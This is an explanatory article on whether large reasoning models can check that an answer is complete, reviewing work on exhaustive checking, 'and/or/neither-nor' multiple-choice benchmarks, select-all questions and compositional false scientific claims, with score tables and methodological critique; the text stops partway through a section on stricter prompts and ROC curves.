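# Can large reasoning models check that an answer is complete?

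## What it means to check that an answer is complete

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The working is called the chain of thought, and a stored example of it is called a reasoning trace. In these traces, models often go back over a draft, redo a calculation or try another method, which is called reflection. Reflection also includes a second pass, in which a user or a program gives the finished answer back to the model for review.

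Long chains of thought have helped models solve hard problems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but that chains of thought can also be irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive. Whether they also let a model check an answer exhaustively is a separate question. An exhaustive check covers every condition, case or candidate that could change the verdict, so a single omission spoils it, however good the rest is.

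Two training methods are relevant to this question. The first uses an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes using this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program compared each final answer with the known one (or ran the model's code against tests), and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. A further reward covered the format, such as putting the working between the right tags, but nothing constrained what the working contained. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer and began to include reflection, which nobody had taught it. The second method, distillation, trains one model on text that another model wrote, in this case reasoning traces.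 According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Correct answers and missing answers

The equation n² = 3n has two whole-number solutions, 0 and 3. A solver who divides both sides by n finds only 3, because dividing by n is valid only when n is not zero. Substituting 3 back into the equation confirms that it is a solution but can't show that 0 is missing, because substitution tests only the values the solver has proposed.

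Factoring does reveal it. With everything moved to one side, the equation becomes n(n − 3) = 0. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so n must be 0 or 3. Substitution can confirm that each of these values is a solution, but it can't show that there are no others.

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) writes the two properties as formulas. Let C be the set of proposed answers, and let P(x) mean that x satisfies the condition.

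- Correctness: for every c in C, P(c) holds.
- Completeness: for every x, if P(x) holds then x is in C.

Neither formula implies the other, as four possible answers to n² = 3n show.

| Proposed answer | Every value correct? | No value missing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {0, 3} | yes | yes |
| {3} | yes | no |
| {0, 3, 5} | no | yes |
| {3, 5} | no | no |

Whether an answer is complete also depends on the domain of possible answers. If the question had asked for positive whole numbers, {3} would have been a complete answer. Yin makes the general point that a guarantee of completeness holds only within a domain declared in advance.

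### Other things that "completeness" can mean

Logicians call a proof system complete if it can prove every formula that is true under all interpretations. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", has a complete proof system. His theorem is about what a set of rules can prove in principle, not about whether a given solver has found all the solutions to an equation.

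Computer scientists call a verifier complete if it accepts every correct input, and sound if it accepts no incorrect one. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to models that check a chain of thought step by step. Flagging a correct step as wrong is a completeness error, and accepting a faulty step is a soundness error. Completeness in this sense describes the checker rather than the answer, so a checker that approves everything makes no completeness errors. A checker that approves the statement "n = 3 is the only solution" makes a soundness error, even though the statement is wrong because it leaves something out. Step-by-step checking can also miss an omission. Balcan and colleagues note that their framework does not certify that a trace makes progress towards an answer, so a trace could contain only valid steps and still stop before dealing with n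 = 0.

In the question about reasoning models, "complete" has its everyday meaning, so an answer or a check is complete when it leaves nothing out.

### Why "all" and "none" cost more than "some"

To show that some whole number solves n² = 3n, it is enough to check that 3 works. Showing that 0 and 3 are the only solutions means ruling out infinitely many other numbers, which is possible only because factoring the equation as n(n − 3) = 0 rules them all out at once. In general, one example proves a "some" claim and one counterexample disproves an "all" claim, but proving an "all" or "none" claim requires either checking every case or giving an argument that covers every case.

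The number of possible cases grows quickly. Twenty yes/no variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible assignments, and a twenty-first variable doubles that. A satisfiability puzzle asks whether any assignment obeys all of a set of rules. With twenty variables, one valid assignment proves that the answer is yes, but proving that the answer is no requires ruling out all 1,048,576.

Even for ordinary requirements, approving and rejecting can take different amounts of checking. A compound constraint is a requirement that joins simpler conditions with "and", "or" or "not". An atomic judgment is a model's verdict on a single one of those conditions. Suppose a tenant wants a flat that has a lift, allows dogs and costs under €1,000 a month. One failed condition is enough to reject a flat, but approving it means checking all three. If the tenant would settle for any one of the three, one satisfied condition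 is enough to approve a flat, but rejecting it means checking them all. If the tenant wants "neither a lift nor a dog ban", approval requires checking both. Whether a verdict requires checking every condition depends on the connective and on whether the verdict is approval or rejection, so the number of conditions is not enough to tell. Over-acceptance is the error of approving an answer or claim that fails at least one required condition.

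### What longer reasoning can add

There is a good theoretical reason to expect long chains of thought to help. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token (a word or a piece of one). A computation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide does not fit into one pass, but writing a token and reading it back adds another pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T steps of chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

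In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models depend on the extra steps. They let open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their chains, erased the chains, and then asked for the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of mathematics problems, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Part of that fall is probably trivial, because a finished chain usually states the answer. Their other test, composing a long sequence of permutations, gives better evidence. In theory, a single pass can do no better than guess at this task once the sequence is long, and without their chains the models' accuracy fell to that level.

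*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a theory of exhaustive checking. It studies three tasks in which the answer can depend on any part of the input: deciding whether a string of digits has more ones than zeros, whether a list contains two numbers that add up with the last one to zero (in modular arithmetic), and whether a path connects two points in a network. If the input is split in two at any point, the paper's abstract model of a language model can carry only a fixed amount of information across the split while it produces a token. The proof constructs more possible beginnings of the input than the model can tell apart, then an ending that gives two of those beginnings different answers. The model has the same information in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. The proof extends this argument to every step of the chain of reasoning,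 and shows that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

In their experiments, the token use of GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on grew roughly linearly on all three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, used even more tokens, and too small a reasoning budget hurt performance substantially. Checks of this kind therefore need long reasoning, but for some checks no realistic length would be enough. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write at most 65,536 tokens per answer. Going through every assignment of twenty yes/no variables would take sixteen times that, even at one token per assignment. A model with this limit has to rule out whole blocks of cases at once or find a general argument. For NP-hard problems, a large family that includes satisfiability, Tomlinson and colleagues note that no chain of polynomial length can always be enough unless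 P = NP, which nobody has proved.

### Why the list may still have holes

A model with room to list every case won't necessarily do so. An outcome reward is the same for a correct final answer whether the model went through all the possibilities or stopped halfway and got lucky.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models do miss parts of a search. They chose eight tasks with a standard procedure, such as listing all the distinct orderings of a set with repeated items, and made the models write each step in a fixed format so that a program could compare the steps with a correct trace. They describe several faults, including "procedure omission", in which the model skips a necessary part of the search or ends it early. On tasks with several solutions, the model then listed only some of them. Their examples include QwQ-32B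 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both reasoning models from early 2025. These examples are better evidence that the fault exists than of how common it is in newer models.

They also give a formula for how omissions add up. Picture a search through a tree of depth d, with m solutions at the tips, and let q be the chance that the model explores both branches at a decision point. The chance of finding at least one solution is

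1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.9, d = 11 and m = 10, this gives about a 98.6% chance of settling a "some" question. On the same assumptions, the chance of finding all ten solutions is q^((d−1)m), or about 0.003%. The true gap would be smaller, because the formula treats the ten paths as independent and real paths share branches. Still, a benchmark that asks for any one solution could make a model look thorough when its search is patchy.

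### The completeness-verification gap

The completeness-verification gap is the fall in a model's accuracy when the verdict depends on an exhaustive check instead of one obvious condition, with the needed facts held equal. This is a working definition, not an established term. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rule-governed decisions, reports a related measure called the "correct-answer warrant gap", which is the share of correct responses whose stated support is incomplete. Unlike the completeness-verification gap, which concerns wrong verdicts, this measure covers only correct responses, including some that took a legitimate shortcut, such as rejecting a case at the first failed rule.

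Holding the facts equal matters because many small errors can look like a failure to check everything. Suppose a model judges each condition correctly 95% of the time, independently, and must approve an item only if it meets all ten conditions. It will wrongly reject about 40% of the good items (1 − 0.95¹⁰) even if it checks every condition. But it will approve an item that fails exactly one condition only about 3% of the time, because it must misjudge that condition and get the other nine right. A high rate of over-acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence of skipped conditions than a drop in overall accuracy. The most convincing evidence would be a model that judges every condition correctly when asked about each alone, but still approves an item that fails one of them.

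The wording of the task can also make a model appear to fail at checking completeness. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), language models acting as judges passed 78–99% of worked solutions from which the experimenters had deleted a required step. But the experimenters had asked the judges to say whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer a missing step from the rest. The paper cautions that the figures do not by themselves show that the judges accept invalid reasoning. It recommends explicitly telling judges to check that every step is present and including control solutions with known errors.

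A fall in accuracy would be evidence against the gap if it were no larger than the errors in atomic judgments predict, or if accuracy fell equally on tasks that are just as long but need no exhaustive check. The breadth of any fall also matters. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates fundamental failures, which come from the design of the models and appear across many tasks, from limitations in one domain and from results that change under small variations of a task. If over-acceptance appeared only in chemistry questions, or disappeared when the prompt was reworded, it would be a real defect but weak support for a general inability to check that nothing is missing.

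## Choosing between answers joined by "and", "or" and "neither/nor"

The smallest exhaustive check has two conditions. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) builds a multiple-choice test from such checks. Each of the four options joins two possible answers with "and", "or" or "neither/nor", and exactly one is right. The questions need only everyday knowledge.

The researchers sampled 5,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, an older set of everyday questions with one correct answer each. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote more possible answers and then cut them to three plausible and four implausible ones per question. A simple program joined these into pairs. This produced 4,999 questions, each with one version for each connective and a "mixed" version in which the options can use different connectives.

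One question in the benchmark is where people throw confetti from the rooftops. The table gives the benchmark's label for each place and the result of joining the two places with each connective.

| Option | First place plausible? | Second place plausible? | "and" | "or" | "neither/nor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: festive parades, isolated parks | yes | no | false | true | false |
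| B: public events, business functions | yes | no | false | true | false |
| C: public events, isolated parks | yes | no | false | true | false |
| D: indoor gatherings, isolated parks | no | no | false | false | true |

The item uses "neither/nor", so the answer is D. With "or", the same pairs would give three right answers, and with "and" they would give none, so the program has to pick different pairs for each version.

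### Scores by connective

The models had to reply with a single letter. The scores below are macro-F1, which measures how reliably a model picks each letter when, and only when, that letter is correct, averaged over the four letters. On this test, macro-F1 is close to plain accuracy, and guessing scores about 25.

| Model | "and" | "or" | Mixed | "neither/nor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 62.2 | 41.8 | 13.1 |
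| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6 | 68.9 | 53.2 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 70.9 | 53.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.1 | 76.7 | 60.9 | 23.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 82.5 | 70.1 | 61.8 | 39.6 |

The Llama and Qwen models are not reasoning models. Google's two Gemini models can reason before answering, but Junias and Pacheco do not say whether reasoning was switched on.

The three open models did worse than guessing on "neither/nor". Llama-3.3-70B got 14.0% of about 250 items right. Random guessing would score that low less than once in ten thousand attempts, so something must have biased the model against the right answer.

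Skipping a condition can't push a solver's accuracy below chance on a "neither/nor" item. Suppose a solver checks only one place in each option, judges it correctly, and guesses among the options that pass. The right option always passes because both of its places are implausible, so even if all four options pass, the solver has a 25% chance of choosing it. But a solver who overlooks the word "neither" and looks for the most plausible pair will never choose D, the correct answer to the confetti item, because it is the only option with no plausible place. Looking for the most plausible pair works on "and" and "or" items because the correct pair is the most plausible one.

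Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes fit this account. When asked where to buy a glass of wine, it chose "neither licensed restaurant nor home kitchen", which rules out the obvious place. Adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't help, even though answering a question with "neither/nor" is odd English and the basic prompt did not explain the convention. With the examples, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 13.4 to 10.7.

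Newer models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that models often give the same answer to a question and to its negation, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?". When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer to the negated one in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced the computation in four of these and concluded that negation weakens the original answer and boosts a favoured alternative, so the model repeats itself if the weakening is too small. This may be why models still choose a very plausible place that a "neither" rules out, though the paper's questions exclude only one answer, not two. Its main comparison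 also gives each model a single score, so it doesn't show what extended reasoning would change.

The "neither/nor" labels are noisy. After two annotators checked the single answers for 250 questions, Junias and Pacheco measured the accuracy of the combined labels as 73.6% for "neither/nor", 89.2% for "and" and 96.4% for "or". A solver who always agreed with the annotators would score only about 74 on "neither/nor". That makes Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's 39.6 look somewhat less bad, but it can't explain a score of 13. The human comparison is of little use because it had only ten items per condition. People got seven of the ten "neither/nor" items right, which is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

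The "and" items are closer to the completeness-verification gap, because a model that notices the correct answer in a pair but overlooks the wrong one will approve the pair. Llama-3.1-8B made this mistake when asked what happens to combustible materials under heat, choosing "ignites rapidly and melts into liquid". But the better models score above 80 on "and" items, and the labels are only 89% accurate, so this error can't have lowered their scores much. Each option also has only two conditions, which leaves little to overlook, and the scores don't show how performance would change with five or ten.

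### Separate verdicts and their combination

To find out where the errors arise, Junias and Pacheco tested the two steps of the task separately on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked about each possible answer alone, the model was right 79% of the time. They then told it whether each answer in a pair was correct and asked only whether the pair satisfied the connective. This is equivalent to looking up a row in a truth table, but the model was right only 69% of the time for "and", 59% for "neither/nor" and 52% for "or".

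In another variant, the model judged each answer alone and a program combined the verdicts using the connective. Accuracy rose from 14% to 47% on "neither/nor" and from 62% to 96% on "or", but fell from 72% to 68% on "and". The model had much the same knowledge as before, so the large gain on "neither/nor" shows that missing knowledge is not the main problem, at least for this model.

Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, developed this idea into a full method, published in August 2026. The model never sees a compound option. The steps are as follows:

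1. A parser splits each option into its connective and its two single answers, which the paper calls atoms. An atom that appears in several options gets only one score.
2. For each atom, the model sees two opposing hypotheses, for example that "public events" fits the question and that it does not, and chooses between them.
3. The probabilities of the two choices, rescaled to add up to 1, become the atom's positive score s⁺ and negative score s⁻.
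4. A calibration step adjusts the scores, using training questions with known answers. The best version also takes into account how an atom ranks among the others in the same question.
5. An integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, chooses the option.

In the program, y is 1 if it accepts an atom and 0 if it rejects it, and x is 1 if an option is valid and 0 if not. For an option with atoms y₁ and y₂, the constraints are:

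- "and": x ≤ y₁, x ≤ y₂, x ≥ y₁ + y₂ − 1
- "or": x ≥ y₁, x ≥ y₂, x ≤ y₁ + y₂
- "neither/nor": x ≤ 1 − y₁, x ≤ 1 − y₂, x ≥ 1 − y₁ − y₂

For "neither/nor", the first two inequalities make the option invalid if the program accepts either atom, and the third makes it valid if the program rejects both. The four x values must also add up to 1, because exactly one option is right. Among the assignments that satisfy these constraints, the program picks the one with the highest total score, which is the sum of s⁺ for each accepted atom and s⁻ for each rejected one.

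This can still go wrong, as in a question about what could have a hot handle. The right option was "cast iron skillet and baking tray", with positive scores of 0.977 and 0.644. A wrong option was "metal saucepan and plastic container", with 0.981 and 0.917. On their own, these scores would make both options valid, so the program has to reverse one of the judgments. Rejecting the baking tray lowers the total by 0.644 − 0.356 = 0.288, while rejecting the plastic container would lower it by 0.834. The program therefore rejects the baking tray and chooses the wrong option. It applied "and" correctly, but the judgment about the plastic container was wrong.

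Overall, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's macro-F1 from 48.3, the best result from prompting it directly, to 77.0. Its score on "neither/nor" rose from 13.9 to 76.8. The method brought no gain on "and", where Llama-3.3-70B scored lower with it (78.3 before calibration) than when answering directly with a chain of thought (84.3).

Most of the improvement comes from splitting the options up. Multiplying the atoms' scores as if they were independent probabilities, without the integer program, gave 72.2. The program added 3.6 points and calibration another 1.2. The program also benefits from the rule that exactly one option is right. When Junias and Pacheco accepted every atom scoring above 0.5 and applied the connectives without that rule, 57.6% of the items ended up with no valid option or with several. A tenant can't assume that exactly one of four flats will be suitable, so the full method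 would not carry over directly to that kind of check.

### Chains of thought and the connectives

Asking the models to reason step by step helped much less. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 45.7 to 48.3 overall, and from 12.1 to 13.9 on "neither/nor". Llama-3.3-70B rose from 17.1 to 23.2 on "neither/nor", which is still no better than guessing.

These are ordinary models told to write out their reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to reason at length. Neither paper tests such models. The first describes one of its models as "reasoning-specialized", but this is Entailer-11B, a 2022 system that builds explanations by working backwards from a conclusion, not a large reasoning model.

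Some evidence suggests that large reasoning models handle the connectives themselves better. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested four of them (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Olmo 3.1 32B Think and a Qwen3 thinking model) on short inferences. They were nearly perfect wherever formal logic and everyday judgment agree. For example, neither supports inferring "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining", or "it must be raining" from "it must be raining or snowing". Rejecting the first inference means noticing that "it is cold" has no support, which is a small exhaustive check. The reasoning models generally rejected both kinds of inference more reliably than the non-reasoning models did.

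The reasoning models even accepted, nearly always, the step from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people find this absurd, but classical logic allows it because an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. The models' behavior here is close to the opposite of Llama-3.1-8B's trouble with supplied verdicts, so the collapse on "neither/nor" may not carry over to them. But the test was small. Ozeki and colleagues used 20 items for each kind of inference, none of them with "neither/nor", and the models judged one conclusion at a time with no tempting alternatives beside it.

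### Selecting every correct option

Select-all questions test completeness more directly, because one missing option makes the answer wrong. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 of them, in areas such as law, biomedicine and news. Each has at least two correct options, and the prompt includes this information. The main measure is exact match, the share of questions for which the model selects all the correct options and no others.

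None of the 27 models scored above 42%. The reasoning models o3 and Grok 3 scored 41.8% and 39.7%, but GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 40.5%, and DeepSeek R1, which is one, scored only 28.2%. The best comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 37.9% with extended thinking and 37.8% without it. Both versions were prompted for a chain of thought, so this compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning, and the training made no visible difference on these questions.

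Models can have a low exact match without skipping options, because small errors of judgment add up. With about nine options per question, a model that judged each option correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right on about 43% of questions, roughly what o3 achieved.

Most models selected too few options, which Xu and colleagues call count bias. On average, Llama 3.1 70B selected 1.12 too few, DeepSeek R1 0.57 too few and o3 0.39 too few. Some of the stronger models had almost no bias. GPT-4.1 selected 0.04 too few on average, Gemini 2.5 with thinking 0.01 too few, and Grok 3 slightly too many. But even these models often selected too many or too few options on individual questions. GPT-4.1 selected the right number for only 46% of the questions.

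Xu and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training and testing on questions with a single answer, but they did not test this. They tried several remedies on three models. Telling the models to examine each option in turn lowered the average exact match from 33.0% to 30.5%, and the models left out even more options. Telling them how many options were correct raised it to 54.0%. Part of that gain is automatic, because knowing the number rules out most possible wrong answers. The gain still suggests that the models often rank the options well but stop selecting them at the wrong point. Even with the number, nearly half of the answers were wrong, so deciding when to stop can't be the whole problem.

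The labels may slightly favour some models, because the annotators who corrected them could see anonymous answers from four models, including o3 and Claude 3.7. The published scores include no models newer than spring 2025.

Junias and Pacheco turned 1,350 SATA-Bench questions into compound options to make a second test for their method, LOGICAL-SATA. The answers depend on a passage of text, which leaves less room for disagreement about what counts as common sense. Two people who answered 40 items without seeing the labels scored 87.5% and 80.0%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as before. The method raised its macro-F1 from 47.6 to 75.6 overall and from 15.2 to 73.4 on "neither/nor". Chain-of-thought prompting helped most on this test, raising Llama-3.3-70B's score on "neither/nor" from 18.9 to 28.9.

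A related problem occurs in "decision models", which are not reasoning models because they return a probability for each option instead of writing text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of them: Jev, Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. In one question, the models had to pick the passages that support the answer to which of two tennis players is older. One passage gave the first player's date of birth and another gave the second's, so both were necessary. All three models put more than 90% of the probability on one passage and less than 10% on the other.

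Across three datasets, the models ranked every correct option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of the lists. But even the best single cut-off for each dataset recovered the exact set of correct options in only 34% to 64% of cases. This is partly because the probabilities must add up to 1, so correct options have to share the total. The models could still share it evenly, but they didn't, even when Munot gave them five identical copies of one correct option. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removes this constraint, but the best cut-off then recovered the exact set in only 24% to 54% of cases.

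## Scientific claims that fail on a less obvious condition

The questions about confetti and tennis players listed their options one by one, but a scientific claim usually combines several conditions in one sentence, so a model has to find them before it can check them. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models check all the conditions in a claim. They asked each model whether a given piece of evidence supported a claim about it. The material came from three existing benchmarks: reports of breast cancer trials (NLI4CT), tables from machine-learning papers (SciTab) and charts from computer science papers (SciVer).

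One trial accepts only Japanese women who have invasive breast cancer, a tumour larger than 2 cm, too much of the protein HER2 and no earlier treatment for the cancer. A false claim about this trial gives the disease and tumour size correctly, but adds that women of any geographic or ethnic background can enrol. A model that checks only the medical requirements will approve the claim.

### The full rule and the shortcut

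Liu and colleagues judge claims by the closed-world assumption, which treats anything as false unless the evidence supports it. They compare this rule with a shortcut they call salient-constraint checking.

- Full rule: accept the claim if, for every condition c in it, one or more pieces of evidence together entail c.
- Shortcut: accept the claim if a single piece of evidence entails c*, the most salient condition.

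A condition is more salient when the evidence bears on it more directly, without combining several pieces. In practice, c* is the main statement of the sentence, which one passage or table cell can confirm.

Most false claims in these benchmarks started out as true ones. For SciVer, experts wrote true claims and then put factual errors into them (Wang, Shen and colleagues, *SCIVER*, 2025). Liu and colleagues argue that such errors affect the most salient condition, such as a number or the direction of a trend. If so, a model can get a perfect score by checking only that condition, because checking one condition and checking all of them give different results only in the last row of this table.

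| Kind of claim | Salient condition | Other conditions | Full rule | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | holds | all hold | accept | accept |
| Ordinary false | fails | all hold | reject | reject |
| Compositional false | holds | at least one fails | reject | accept |

This account slightly oversimplifies the benchmarks. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) say that the claims in *SCITAB* already require a reader to combine several parts of a table. According to *NLI4CT* (2023), experts similarly wrote the trial claims so that readers would need several rows of a report. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the ordinary false claims fail on the salient condition.

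The chart tests used only SciVer's "direct reasoning" claims, which depend on a single piece of information. In SciVer's own tests, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, correctly judged 85.0% of those claims but 67.6% of claims that need analysis and specialist knowledge. So accuracy can fall just because a claim is harder, even when its error is of the ordinary kind.

### Building the false claims

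To produce compositional false claims, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, write a graph with three layers for each true claim.

1. The observation layer has five facts that a reader can find directly in the evidence.
2. The context layer has three statements, each combining at least two of those facts.
3. The interpretation layer has three conclusions, each combining at least two context statements.

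GPT-5-mini then changed one context or interpretation statement, left the observations unchanged, and wrote a claim that fitted the changed version. In the trial example, the observations are the five requirements. One context statement is that only Japanese women with invasive breast cancer are eligible. GPT-5-mini changed it to make women of any nationality eligible and wrote the false claim to fit.

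The instructions to GPT-5-mini ruled out claims that a single sentence could refute. The trial claim breaks this rule, because the line about Japanese women alone refutes the claim. The set therefore seems to mix conditions that are easy to overlook with conditions that take some inference to judge. A model can fail on the second kind even if it checks every condition.

One of the researchers reviewed all 685 claims and kept 583, or 85%. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous. The reviewer could see which statement GPT-5-mini had changed, which may have made some ambiguous claims look clearly false. In a published example, the true claim is that a model using a method called TVmax has the highest accuracy in a table. GPT-5-mini changed this to say that TVmax models consistently have the highest accuracy across all settings. A TVmax model does come first in two of the table's three settings.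 The changed statement is false mainly because the third setting has no TVmax model, so a careful reader could reasonably accept it.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no generally adopted language for stating a claim's full scope, such as the population and period it covers. Without one, disagreements about which conditions a claim contains are hard to avoid.

Liu and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for their results. The new claims are longer than the ordinary ones, so the team rewrote 50 ordinary false claims per benchmark in a longer, more formal style. The models rejected these about as often as the originals. GPT-5-mini both wrote the claims and took the test, so the team had Google's Gemini-3.0-Flash rephrase 50 claims per benchmark. GPT-5-mini did better on its own wording for tables (82% against 74%) but worse for charts (66% against 78%),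 so its own wording gave it no consistent advantage.

### Results by model

Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of ordinary false claims that a model rejected, then the percentage of compositional ones. The last column gives the percentage of true claims it accepted for trials, tables and charts, in that order.

| Model | Trials | Tables | Charts | True claims accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
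| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 | 80.2 / 75.5 / 55.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 | 83.7 / 79.0 / 78.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 | 86.1 / 84.0 / 78.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 | 71.3 / 58.5 / 66.7 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 | 86.1 / 87.0 / 75.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 | 84.2 / 66.5 / 65.3 |
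| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 | 75.7 / 75.0 / 52.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 | 76.2 / 65.5 / 52.6 |

GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are reasoning models, but GPT-4o-mini is not. The other five can answer with or without extended reasoning. Liu and colleagues do not say which setting they used.

Every model did worse on the compositional false claims on all three benchmarks, but by very different amounts. On charts, Gemini-3.0-Flash fell by 26.7 points and GPT-5.4 by 4.8. (The text of the paper puts the drops on trial claims at 3.0 to 12.7 points, but its table shows 5.4 to 14.2.)

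A model that always took the shortcut would accept true claims and compositional false ones about equally often, because the salient condition holds in both. But Gemini-3.0-Flash accepted 75.6% of the true chart claims and only 39.4% of the compositional false ones. For GPT-5.4 on tables, the figures were 75.5% and 9.0%. The models must often be checking more than the salient condition, so Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they call the shortcut the models' default procedure. They treat any drop as a sign of the shortcut, but a model that checked every condition and misjudged the harder ones would also show a drop.

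Some of the models with small drops also wrongly rejected many true claims. GPT-5.4 rejected 44% of the true chart claims, and both Claude models rejected 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute the Claude models' results to safety training that makes them reject claims too readily. That can't be the whole explanation, because on tables Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted more true claims than Gemini-2.5-Flash and fewer compositional false ones. Some of the rejected table claims that were labelled true may also be ambiguous. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025), which builds on SciTab, removed all the ambiguous cases and was left with 372 of 868 claims.

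Liu and colleagues also tested Alibaba's open Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which makes them large reasoning models. Larger versions rejected more of the compositional false claims, but still a smaller share than of the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about trials and 73.4% of the compositional ones. The gap was narrower for claims about tables. For claims about charts, larger models showed only limited improvement.

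The gap in small models depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. On tables at temperature 0, the smallest Qwen3 model rejected 86.5% of ordinary false claims but only 27% of compositional ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model had a gap of 8 points. At temperature 1, the smallest model had no gap. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with thinking switched off, so these figures can't show whether reasoning narrows the gap.

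### Supplying the facts and the links between them

A model could accept a compositional false claim because it never found the relevant facts, or because it found them and did not put them together. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues gave the eight models different amounts of help:

- only the evidence and the claim
- the five observations as well
- the observations and the context statements
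- the full graph, including the interpretations

With only the isolated observations, accuracy on the compositional false claims stayed flat on trials, rose slightly on tables and fell on charts. Adding the context statements raised accuracy on all three. With the full graph, accuracy came close to the maximum on trials and tables, but on charts it only returned to its starting level, perhaps because the written descriptions interfered with reading the image. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have the facts but can't combine them.

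This experiment comes closest to measuring the completeness-verification gap because it is designed to hold the needed facts equal, though it doesn't always do so. In one chart example, the true claim is that one model scores about 0.15 higher than a baseline at noise level 3. The false claim extends this advantage to most of the chart's nine noise levels. Checking the false claim requires comparing the two models at every level, but the five observations cover only the legend, the axes and level 3. They omit the facts that would refute the claim and draw attention to the one level where the advantage holds. If many chart items are like this, it would explain why the observations lowered accuracy.

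The context statements have the opposite problem, because they can give the answer away. In the trial example, one of them is that only Japanese women are eligible, which is what the claim gets wrong. This spares the model an inference, but it also points to a condition that the model might have skipped. The gain therefore can't show whether the models had failed to make the inference or had skipped the condition. A useful control would have been to supply context statements unrelated to the error. The published results also cover only false claims, so the extra text may just have made the models more likely to reject any claim.

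### Stricter instructions and the ROC curve

If models take a shortcut by default, telling them to check every part of a claim should help. Liu and colleagues tested this on one model, Gemini-3.0-Flash. One prompt told it to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part. Another used the opposite, "open-world" rule, which forbids rejecting a claim just because evidence is missing. Two more prompts combined these rules with forced listing, which required the model to first break the claim into its smallest parts and check each one.

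The researchers plotted the results as an ROC curve. The vertical axis shows the share of true claims that a judge accepts, and the horizontal axis shows the share of false claims it accepts. Each prompt gives one point, and guessing gives a diagonal line. If a judge becomes stricter without getting better at telling true claims from false ones, it accepts fewer of both, and its point moves down and to the left along the same curve. If it gets better at telling them apart, its point moves to a higher curve, closer to the top left corner, where a judge would accept every true claim and no false ones.

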